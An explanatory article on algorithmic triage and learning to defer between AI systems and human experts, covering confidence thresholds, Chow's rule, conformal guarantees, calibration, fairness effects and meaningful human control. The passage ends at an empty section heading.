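# Learning to Defer and Algorithmic Triage Between AI Systems and Human Experts

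## Sending each case to a machine or a person

Algorithmic triage divides a stream of decisions between an AI system and human experts. The machine decides the cases it is likely to get right, and people examine the rest. Social media companies moderate posts this way, and researchers have tested the idea on medical images. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains the rule that assigns cases, using data on how accurate the machine and the expert are. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced it under that name in *Predict Responsibly*. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that automating a task also involves a "meta-decision" about which cases to automate. They objected that most discussion of automation compared machines and experts on average, as if the only options were to automate every case or none.

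### How a case travels

A case is anything that needs a decision, such as a photograph of a mole or a post that may break a platform's rules. A model, meaning a program that has learned from past examples, takes a case and returns an answer with a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A model that chooses between fixed labels usually gives each label a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, and that probability can serve as the confidence score. With a chatbot, the operator can ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

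A router, which is a rule or a model, then determines whether the machine or a person settles the case. Deferral means passing a case to a person. Coverage is the share of all cases that the machine settles, and a machine-decided case is one it settles without anyone examining it.

The model and the router can be separate pieces of software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a Facebook or Instagram post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Meta then trains the model on the reviewers' decisions, so those decisions also affect how much work reviewers receive later.

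### Three kinds of router

The simplest router is a fixed rule about types of case. The European Union has written one into law for ETIAS, its planned online travel permit for foreign visitors to the Schengen area. According to The Connexion's *What is Etias and who does it affect?*, ETIAS is expected to launch in late 2026 with a six-month phase-in. The rule is in Article 21 of the regulation, in the chapter *Creation of the application file and examination of the application*. If the automated checks on an application produce no hit, the central system issues the permit. If they produce a hit, a verification step follows, and the file goes to manual processing if the match is confirmed or doubts about identity remain. An application with a yes answer to certain questions on the form goes to a national office even without any other hit. Only a national office can therefore refuse a permit.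 The rule doesn't use a confidence score, and anyone who reads the article can work out where a given file will go.

A threshold router sends a case to a person when the model's confidence score falls below a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and gives people more work. Setting it is as much a policy choice as an engineering one, since the same model with a different threshold produces different decisions. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said in January 2025 that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta did not promise that a person would review everything below the new threshold. For less severe violations, Zuckerberg said, the company would wait for someone to report the post.

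A threshold doesn't account for who receives the case. Madras and colleagues showed why that matters using the example of a model that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer. Suppose the model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, and its low scores send all of them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low score. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should defer more often than its own score would suggest. The remedy is a router that learns from the accuracy of both the model and the doctor. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) describes how one might train such a router in dermatology by comparing the doctor's answers on past cases with the correct labels. The router learns to predict which cases the machine would get right and which are better left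 to people. This requires past cases with both the human answer and the correct answer on record, which many workplaces don't have.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that delegation shifts the burden onto the router, which has to identify which cases the system handles better and which the expert does. Often the reason for wanting an expert is that they have information the system cannot observe, such as what they know from years of acquaintance with a patient. When the expert relies on such information, the router cannot identify these cases perfectly.

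### Advice is a different arrangement

Under all three routers, some cases never reach a person. When the machine only gives advice, it answers every case, and a person sees its answer and makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might consult image-analysis software before writing a report. Nalisnick and colleagues call advice by far the most popular way of teaming people with AI.

Advice has a clear advantage over deferral because it can combine two sources of information in a single decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which each case has two features and belongs to one of four classes. The machine is given one feature and the expert the other, and neither can reliably identify the class alone. Deferring to the expert only replaces one feature with the other, while someone who had both could do better.

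When the machine only advises, people still have to spend time making every decision. This approach also depends on people using the machine's answers sensibly, and Punzi and colleagues review evidence that they often do not. Some reviewers reject good answers after seeing the machine fail, and others accept bad ones without scrutiny. The survey presents deferral partly as a remedy for this, since it reserves human attention for the cases where it helps most.

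### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how triage can improve accuracy and where its errors occur. Out of 1,000 cases, the model's confidence score is above the threshold on 900, and the model is right on 98% of those. It is right on 60% of the 100 cases below the threshold. A person working alone is right on 90% of each group.

| Arrangement | Right among the 900 | Right among the 100 | Total right | Cases a person decides |
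|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 882 | 60 | 942 | 0 |
| Person alone | 810 | 90 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Triage | 882 | 90 | 972 | 100 |
| Triage, if the person is right on only 60% of the hard cases | 882 | 60 | 942 | 100 |

Triage makes 28 errors, 30 fewer than the model alone and 72 fewer than the person alone. Coverage, the share of cases the machine decides, is 90%, so the person reviews a tenth of the cases. The person makes 10 of the errors, and the machine makes the other 18 in cases that nobody reviewed.

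If the person also decided the 900 cases where the machine is confident, errors on those cases would rise from 18 to 90. An operator who cares only about the total number of errors therefore has good reason to keep people away from those cases, which is a problem for anyone who wants people to stay in charge of them.

The gain depends on the person getting 90% of the second group right. If the cases that are hard for the model are equally hard for the person, who then gets 60% of them right, the total falls back to 942 and the hundred human decisions add nothing. Punzi and colleagues consider this a real possibility for routers that look only at the model, because the expert "may find the same difficulties". They add that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much such routers help in practice. The calculation should therefore use the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases rather than their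 average accuracy over all cases.

Raghu and colleagues found a pattern like the favourable one in real data, using photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, compared with about 4% for an algorithm that judged every photograph and about 3.5% for triage. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so its average error rate combined a large group that it judged safely with a small group that it judged badly. However, part of the improvement came from using the doctors' saved time to have several of them judge each remaining photograph. The invented example doesn't include these extra opinions, and a hospital that used triage to cut staff wouldn't have them either.

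### When the score misleads

The example also assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies, so nine in ten answers that score 0.9 should be right. If the scores run too high, some hard cases pass the threshold and stay with the machine. Suppose half of the 100 hard cases wrongly receive a high score. The person sees only 50 of them and gets 45 right, the machine gets 30 of the other 50 right, and the total number of correct answers drops from 972 to 957. That is still better than the model alone, but the errors in cases that no person examined rise from 18 to 38.

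Calibration alone is not enough, because a useful score also has to separate the cases. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that calibration always holds relative to some grouping of the cases, and that the groups can be very coarse. The model in the example is right on 94.2% of cases overall, so if it gave every answer a score of 0.942, it would be calibrated over the whole thousand. But a router couldn't use that score to decide which cases to send to a person, because every case would have the same one.

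*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews findings that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text but become much less so during the later training that turns them into assistants. One suspected cause is that the scoring system used in this later training tends to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

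ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 difficult multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They graded the models by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25% each time earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities lay either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. With scores like those, a threshold would catch the admitted guesses and let the confident mistakes through. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is thin support for a gap between the two qualities, since the two models in question both have a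 reported score of 0.103. Newer models have since overtaken all 15, and questions chosen to trip models up are a poor guide to everyday error rates. An operator would have to check the scores on the cases the system will actually handle.

### Whether people remain in control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, determine consequential decisions and answer for them. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it expressed the demand that humans stay in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*). Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, trace its spread to medical diagnosis, automated vehicles and content moderation. Philosophers have proposed conditions for meaningful control, but what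 makes control meaningful is still disputed, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law. There is wide agreement that having a human somewhere in the process is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that a person "in the loop" may be able to influence some parts of a process but not others that may matter more morally.

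Triage fits that description closely. The person in the example has full authority over 100 cases and none over the other 900, and did not choose which 100 would arrive. Real systems handle far more cases. Social Media Today reports, from TikTok's filing under the EU's Digital Services Act, that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them (roughly 98 million) automatically and without human review. The European Commission's database of moderation decisions listed about 3.8 billion over six months, 43% of them fully automated. Both figures count only actions against content, so they exclude posts that a model wrongly left alone.

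The defence is that people exercise control at a higher level, because they write the rules, set the threshold and can change either. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* makes this case, adding that people handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions". However, a confidence score measures how likely an answer is to be right. A case that is easy for the model can still be serious for the person it concerns, so routing by stakes would need a separate rule.

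Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system in which software scores recorded job interviews, the employer sets a passing score, and the system lists the candidates who pass. Neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores. Although the employer chose the passing score, it is unclear whether the employer decided anything about a particular candidate. The same doubt applies to every case decided by a machine, which leaves open whether people remain in control under triage or the routing system effectively determines the outcome.

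Theory can show which router makes the fewest errors under stated assumptions, but not whether real experts satisfy those assumptions. In replays, researchers apply a router to decisions that experts have already made. The human errors are real, but the experts did not know that a machine would be choosing cases for them. Researchers can use experiments to put people in that position and observe what they do. Clinical trials of breast screening follow actual patients, but they cover only one medical task.

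None of this reveals much about the individual cases machines decide, where errors like the 18 occur. Someone has to reopen the file to find those errors. An appeal reopens it when the person affected notices and objects, while a random audit has people examine cases picked by chance, including those nobody complained about. Military practice has an explicit rule on human judgment but leaves very little time to exercise it. Legal and philosophical arguments contain no measurements, but they address the dispute over what would count as control, which an error rate cannot settle.

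## Theory: abstaining when the model is unsure

The theory behind the threshold router began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine that reads deteriorated print and can either name a character or reject it. The best machine was the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The central rule in this work, now known as Chow's rule, takes a few lines to derive.

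### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of c whatever the true label is. Let p be the probability of the most likely label for a given case. A model that answers with that label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected loss when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c.

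Suppose an error costs a company £50 and a human review costs £5. Dividing both by £50 gives c = 0.1 and a threshold of 1 − c = 0.9. If the top label has a probability of 0.97, answering costs £1.50 on average, which is less than the review. At 0.80 it costs £10, so the review is cheaper. If reviews cost only £1, the threshold would rise to 0.98 and the first case would go to a person too.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining. Suppose a missed melanoma has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and a doctor's review 0.05. A mole with a 6% chance of being a melanoma goes to a doctor, because even the better answer, "harmless", has an expected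 loss of 0.06. A mole with a 90% chance is automatically labelled "melanoma", because the expected loss from a false alarm is only 0.01. The doctor sees the first mole even though the model is more certain about it (94%) than about the second (90%). This is one way to account for stakes when routing cases, provided someone has assigned a loss to each kind of error.

Often nobody can say how the cost of an error compares with the cost of a review. Franc and colleagues note that the two may come in different units, and in medicine or military targeting an error may cause a death. An operator can instead cap the error rate on answered cases and maximise coverage, the share of cases the model answers, or fix the coverage that staffing requires and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions can be solved by setting a threshold on each case's expected cost, with a random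 choice needed at most for cases exactly on the threshold. They knew of no earlier formal definition of the fixed-coverage version. However, the abstract of Chow's 1957 paper already mentions minimising errors for a given rejection rate, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with the solution.

A cap on the error rate applies to the average, so individual cases can exceed it. In the earlier example, the machine decided 900 cases with 18 errors, a rate of 2%. Those could be 800 cases with a 1% risk of error each and 100 with a 10% risk each. A router that maximizes coverage under a 2% cap would correctly answer all 900, but the people in the 100 riskier cases would face five times the capped rate.

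### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among answered cases at every level of coverage. To draw it, an engineer takes labelled cases not used in training and sorts them from highest to lowest confidence score. The engineer then goes down the list and, after each case, records the share of all cases answered so far and the share of those answers that are wrong.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) reports points on such a curve for a model that assigns each hospital stay to one of 12 care pathways. The data are 10,000 stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

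| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

A hospital that tolerates 10% errors would look for the first figure below 10% in the last column, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The machine would then decide 3% of stays and people would handle the other 97%. If the hospital had staff for only 77% of stays, it would have to choose the threshold from the coverage column instead. That threshold is 0.4, at which more than a third of the machine's answers would be wrong.

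Some of this abstention is unavoidable with so weak a model. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites Kotte's proof of a lower limit on abstention for methods that assume nothing about how the cases are distributed. If a model's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, any such method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases. A router that dropped only wrong answers would reach the target after dropping this share. For the hospital model and a target of 7%, the limit is about 63%. The model abstains on 97%, so most of the remaining 34 points come from right answers that it ranked too low.

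Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between a model's curve and that of a perfect ranking the selective-classification gap. The model in the thousand-case example was right on 942 cases, so with a perfect ranking it could settle 942 without an error. It settled 900 with 18 errors, so its accuracy on those cases was 98% instead of 100%, a gap of two percentage points at 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: cases that are unpredictable from the input, models too weak for the task, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small held-out samples, and training flaws or changed data.

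### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold read straight off the curve tends to look better than it is, because the engineer picked it for doing well on a finite held-out sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a correction that works with any trained classifier. The operator sets a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as one in a thousand.

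The method tries a threshold and counts the errors among the held-out cases above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. For example, a model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting 300 answers in a row right, so 300 correct answers in a row support a claim of "under 1%" with only 95% confidence. Reaching 99.9% confidence would require about 690. If the calculated rate is below the target, the method tries a more permissive threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. With 5,000 held-out cases, the search takes 13 steps. Each step is another chance for a lucky sample to make the error rate look too low, so the method divides the acceptable chance of failure by 13.

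Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true error rate would exceed the target. With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of about 5,000 new photographs and got 0.92% of its answers wrong. ImageNet, with a thousand classes, was much harder. With a target of 2%, one network answered 23% of the photographs and another answered 26%. Both networks and their coverage figures are now outdated, but the calculation does not depend on the network. It also does not require calibrated scores, because it uses only their order. If the order is poor, the statistical bound remains valid, but it is harder to reach the target or keep coverage high.

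### Conformal methods and language models

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses these sets to decide whether the model or a person handles each case. It takes 1,000 cases with known labels and scores how untypical each true label is under the model, using a measure such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. Suppose 95% of these scores are below 0.8. For each new case, the set then includes every label with a probability above 0.2, and about 95% of such sets will contain the true label. The model answers if the set has exactly one label; otherwise, the case goes to a person. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 produce a set of one label, while 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 produce a set of two.

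The 95% applies to all the sets together. Out of 1,000 sets, 50 may miss the true label. If 400 of the sets contain a single label and all 50 misses are among them, the machine is wrong on 12.5% of the cases it decides.

Language models need a different kind of score because they write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. An operator can ask the model the same question several times and measure how many replies agree, a score called self-consistency. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, to limit how often a language model gives a confident wrong answer. The limit applies to the share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, and the paper notes that a model that always abstained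 would satisfy it. This share can also understate how often the model's answers are wrong. If a model answers only 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 18 wrong, its errors are 1.8% of all questions but 18% of its answers.

Controlling the error rate among answers is harder. When a model takes on more cases, its count of wrong answers cannot fall, but its error rate rises with each new wrong answer and falls with each new right one. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that moves in one direction, so its usual theorem does not apply directly, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. The mathematics is still unsettled. In November 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues published *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, which gives a counterexample to a method from the same year. That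 method used the most permissive threshold that met the target on the calibration data, and the counterexample shows that its true error rate can exceed the target. Their repair starts from a cautious threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it by a limited number of cases. On three question-answering benchmarks, the repair let the model answer more questions than the cautious threshold alone, but it gained little where the safety margin was small.

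All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases makes no statistical difference. New slang on a social media platform or a new scanner in a hospital can break both assumptions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its threshold on held-out data but does not claim a conformal guarantee, citing changing data as one reason. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* argues that, for models that turn questions into database queries, the reported error rate also depends on the labels used to mark answers right or wrong.

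### Confident errors

Chow's rule requires the true probability of each label, but a model only estimates it. If a model gives a score of 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 accepts them at an expected cost of 0.2, twice the cost of abstaining in the £50 example. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Deep networks made the problem more pressing. Doku cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks could be sharply overconfident.

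Recalibration solves part of this. An engineer compares scores with results on held-out data and rescales them, so that 0.95 becomes 0.80 and those answers fall below the threshold of 0.9. But most rescaling preserves the order of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot point out that, at any given coverage, the machine then answers the same cases as before. They also tested temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that can reorder cases slightly, on photographs in a hundred classes. This made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed the order.

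All of these schemes accept a wrong answer if its confidence score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to catch a high-scoring error would also send many correct answers to people. Asking a language model the same question again does not help if it gives the same wrong answer every time, because that answer gets the highest possible self-consistency score. Only an appeal or a random audit would reveal the error.

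Such errors become more common when the data change. When Rabanser and Papernot distorted photographs, the gap grew with the severity of the distortion. They also found a gap in cancer detection when the test images came from a hospital outside the training data. A router should defer more often under these conditions, but it defers too little.

### Groups that lose from abstention

Confident errors can also concentrate in one group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five datasets in which earlier work had found misleading shortcuts. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. Blond hair is correlated with being female in these photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples show blond men. They then raised the threshold and measured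 each group's accuracy. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the accuracy of the group that started lowest did not follow this pattern.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading shortcut | Accuracy on the worst group as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
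| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | A support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose more slowly than in other groups |

Even in the most favourable result, abstaining widened the accuracy gap between groups. When the MultiNLI model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

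Abstention can lower accuracy on a group. In an invented example, the model gets 40 of a group's 100 photographs right and 60 wrong. Because it relies on the shortcut, it is confident in 30 of its wrong answers but only 10 of its right ones. A threshold that removes the unsure answers leaves 10 right and 30 wrong, so accuracy drops from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a family of symmetric confidence distributions that includes the bell curve, abstention raises accuracy on a group if the model starts out right more than half the time and lowers it if the model starts below half. Average accuracy across all groups can still improve because the other groups are larger.

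The harm to people is clearest in the X-ray case. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no drain, including some who have not yet been diagnosed or treated. If the model confidently predicted "no fluid" for one of these patients, it would not pass the X-ray to a radiologist.

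These datasets cannot show how common the problem is, because Jones and colleagues chose them for their shortcuts and, in the X-ray set, strengthened the shortcut by selecting the training examples. The models are also old. The study measured accuracy only on the cases the machine answered, so a group could still gain overall if people did well on its deferred cases. But the arithmetic applies to any model whose confident errors cluster in one group, and a guaranteed error rate for the whole population would not reveal the problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) is part of newer work on guarantees that hold for each group.

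As a remedy, Jones and colleagues also tried training models to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Groups then had similar accuracies before abstention, and abstention consistently improved accuracy for the worst group. The method requires group labels for the training examples, which operators often lack.

### When a higher threshold helps

Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases. The condition is that no band of scores may be more accurate than all the answers above it taken together. Suppose answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7 are right 90% of the time, and answers scored above 0.7 only 85%. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 then removes the better answers, and accuracy falls. The condition nearly restates the conclusion, and Doku concedes that it essentially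 requires confidence to mean what it should. It is useful in practice because an operator can test it on held-out data before switching a router on. The hospital model passed this test, with accuracy increasing across all five score bands.

The more useful part of the paper explains why the condition fails. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by a change in the world, and tests both on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For users the model had never seen, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system abstained on up to a quarter of its predictions. For ratings made later than the training data, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention, then rose to 1.035. A film and a viewer with long histories received a high confidence score even if the viewer's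 taste had since changed.

Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the scores contained no information about changing tastes. Using disagreement among five models worked better, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small rise along the way. The differences are all slight, the failure comes from a single dataset, and a count of ratings is a cruder signal than most routers use. Still, the experiment shows that abstaining more can make the remaining answers worse, and that new thresholds cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

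### The constant in the rule

Chow's rule summarizes what happens after the model abstains in a single constant, c. When a person takes the case, c is the value of that person's time plus the expected loss from their mistakes. If the time is valued at 0.02 and the person is wrong on 8% of cases on average, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

When the model is 85% sure, the rule defers the case to a person. If the person gets cases of this kind wrong 30% of the time, deferring raises the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.32. When the model is 95% sure, it answers, with an expected loss of 0.05. A person who knows more about the case might be wrong only 1% of the time, so deferring would lower the expected loss to 0.03. Better calibration would not correct either decision, because the model's probabilities are already accurate in both cases. Correcting these decisions requires an estimate of how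 likely the person is to be wrong on each case, which routers that model the human are designed to provide.

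## Theory: learning when the human would do better

Learning to defer replaces the constant in Chow's rule with the expert's chance of error on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a loss for the machine and expert together. When the machine answers, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the machine defers, the loss is a penalty c for the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. The aim is to minimize the average loss over all cases.

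### The best rule

For a single case, let p be the probability of the most likely label, and let q be the probability that the expert gets a case like this one right. If the machine answers, the expected loss is 1 − p. If it defers, the expected loss is 1 − q + c, where c is the penalty for asking the expert. So the machine should defer when q − c is greater than p, which means the expert's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than c.

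The expert may have information that the router doesn't receive, so q is an average over all cases with the same router inputs.

The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8 on two invented cases, with a consultation cost of 0.02.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is right | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the human is right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Expected loss if the machine answers | 0.30 | 0.10 |
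| Expected loss if the human decides | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | Defers | Machine answers |
| Best rule | Machine answers | Defers |

The threshold leads to the worse choice in both cases, for a combined expected loss of 0.52 instead of 0.35. Moving the threshold can't correct both choices, because any threshold high enough to defer case B also defers case A. If the consultation cost rose above 0.07, the machine should keep case B as well.

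If the expert were equally good at every case, q − c would be constant and the best rule would again be a threshold. Madras and colleagues proved that, under their training objective, learning to defer likewise reduces to ordinary abstention when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

### Routing around a biased expert

Madras and colleagues trained a model together with a router that predicted, for each case, whether the model or the decision-maker would have the lower loss. Real decision records were hard to obtain, so they used neural networks as stand-ins for people. One of their two datasets, COMPAS, covers American criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The simulated judge had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for the model, because its input also included whether each defendant went on to reoffend violently. No real judge could know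 this, and in some cases it reveals the answer.

They measured unfairness as the gap between Black and other defendants in the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. They trained a heavily biased decision-maker by rewarding it for widening that gap. They then added a penalty for the gap to the router's training objective and compared this router with one that had the same penalty but did not account for the decision-maker. The router that accounted for the decision-maker achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness. It deferred at different rates for the two groups, which counteracted the bias, and also adjusted how much it deferred overall.

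In another test, they reversed 30% of the stand-in's decisions about younger defendants. The stand-in was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two still beat either one alone. The router deferred more of the older defendants' cases, on which the stand-in was still reliable.

One version of the method learns separate thresholds for each group, so it could send one defendant to a judge and another with the same score to a machine because of their race. The fairness measure does not capture this unequal access to a human decision, which may grow even as the gap in error rates between groups narrows. The method can also correct a bias only if it is detectable by comparing decisions with recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased in the same way as the decisions, the router will treat the biased decisions as accurate.

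Without a fairness penalty, routing can make a system less fair than the model alone, even when the expert is fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured the gap between the two groups in how often acceptable tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap was 0.226 for the model and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for a system that used the prediction of whichever was more confident. A gap can widen this way if most of the tweets sent to the expert come from the group that the model already treated better. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce the gap compared with the confidence-based system.

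### A loss that training can minimise

A neural network learns by small adjustments to its internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss gives no such direction because it counts errors, and that count stays constant until a decision flips, then jumps. For example, moving a score from 0.61 to 0.62 without changing the decision leaves the number of errors the same. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count.

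Minimizing a surrogate loss may not minimize the loss it stands in for. Mozannar and Sontag extended the objective of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels and proved that it can have this flaw. In a test on small photographs, a router trained with this objective learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training photographs fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model always looked like the better choice.

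Their own surrogate treats "defer" as an extra label. For a task with two labels, the network produces three scores, and a function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The machine defers if "defer" has the largest share. The loss on each training example is:

loss = −log(share of the correct label) − e × log(share of "defer")

Here e is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. The label term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the share of the correct label grows. The deferral term appears only when the expert was right, and it shrinks as the share of "defer" grows.

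Suppose a post is harmful and the network gives "harmful" a share of 0.4, "harmless" 0.3 and "defer" 0.3. If the expert got this post wrong, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and training raises the share of "harmful" and lowers the other two. If the expert got it right, the deferral term adds −log 0.3, or 1.20, to the loss, and training raises both "harmful" and "defer" and lowers "harmless".

Over many similar cases, these adjustments balance out. Each label's share settles at its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share of "defer" at q divided by 1 + q. In case B, the top label gets 0.90/1.97, or 0.46, and "defer" gets 0.97/1.97, or 0.49, so the machine defers. In case A, the top label gets 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.38, so the machine answers. Every option is divided by the same number, so the best choice always has the largest share. This version of the loss leaves out the consultation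 cost, which a more general form can include.

A surrogate loss is consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, so consistency is limited evidence of how a particular network will perform.

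In their experiments, the benefit was largest when data was scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who was perfect on five of ten classes, their system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that trained the model and an estimate of the expert's accuracy separately. On the tweets, with an expert who was less accurate on African-American English, the two approaches were almost equally accurate, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

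### Estimating how often the human is right

The best rule depends only on whether q − c is larger than p, but an operator may also want to know q. A hospital might need q to tell patients how reliable the doctors are on deferred cases, or to recalculate the rule when the cost of a doctor's time changes.

In principle, the surrogate provides this estimate. If the share of "defer" is s, then q is s/(1 − s), so a share of 0.492 gives 0.97. A perfect expert corresponds to a share of 0.5. But softmax allows any share between 0 and 1, and a share of 0.6 would imply that the expert has a 150% chance of being right.

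Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that such impossible estimates are common in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of photographs and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the 10,000 test photographs. Even after they capped these estimates at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points.

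Their repair replaces the shared softmax with three separate yes-or-no questions: whether the post is harmful, whether it is harmless, and whether the expert would be right. The network answers each with its own probability between 0 and 1. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, and Verma and Nalisnick proved that the new surrogate is also consistent. Its accuracy was at least comparable on photographs of skin lesions, galaxy images and hate speech. The drawback is that the label probabilities no longer add up to 1, so they do not form a proper distribution over the labels.

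### Models with limited capacity

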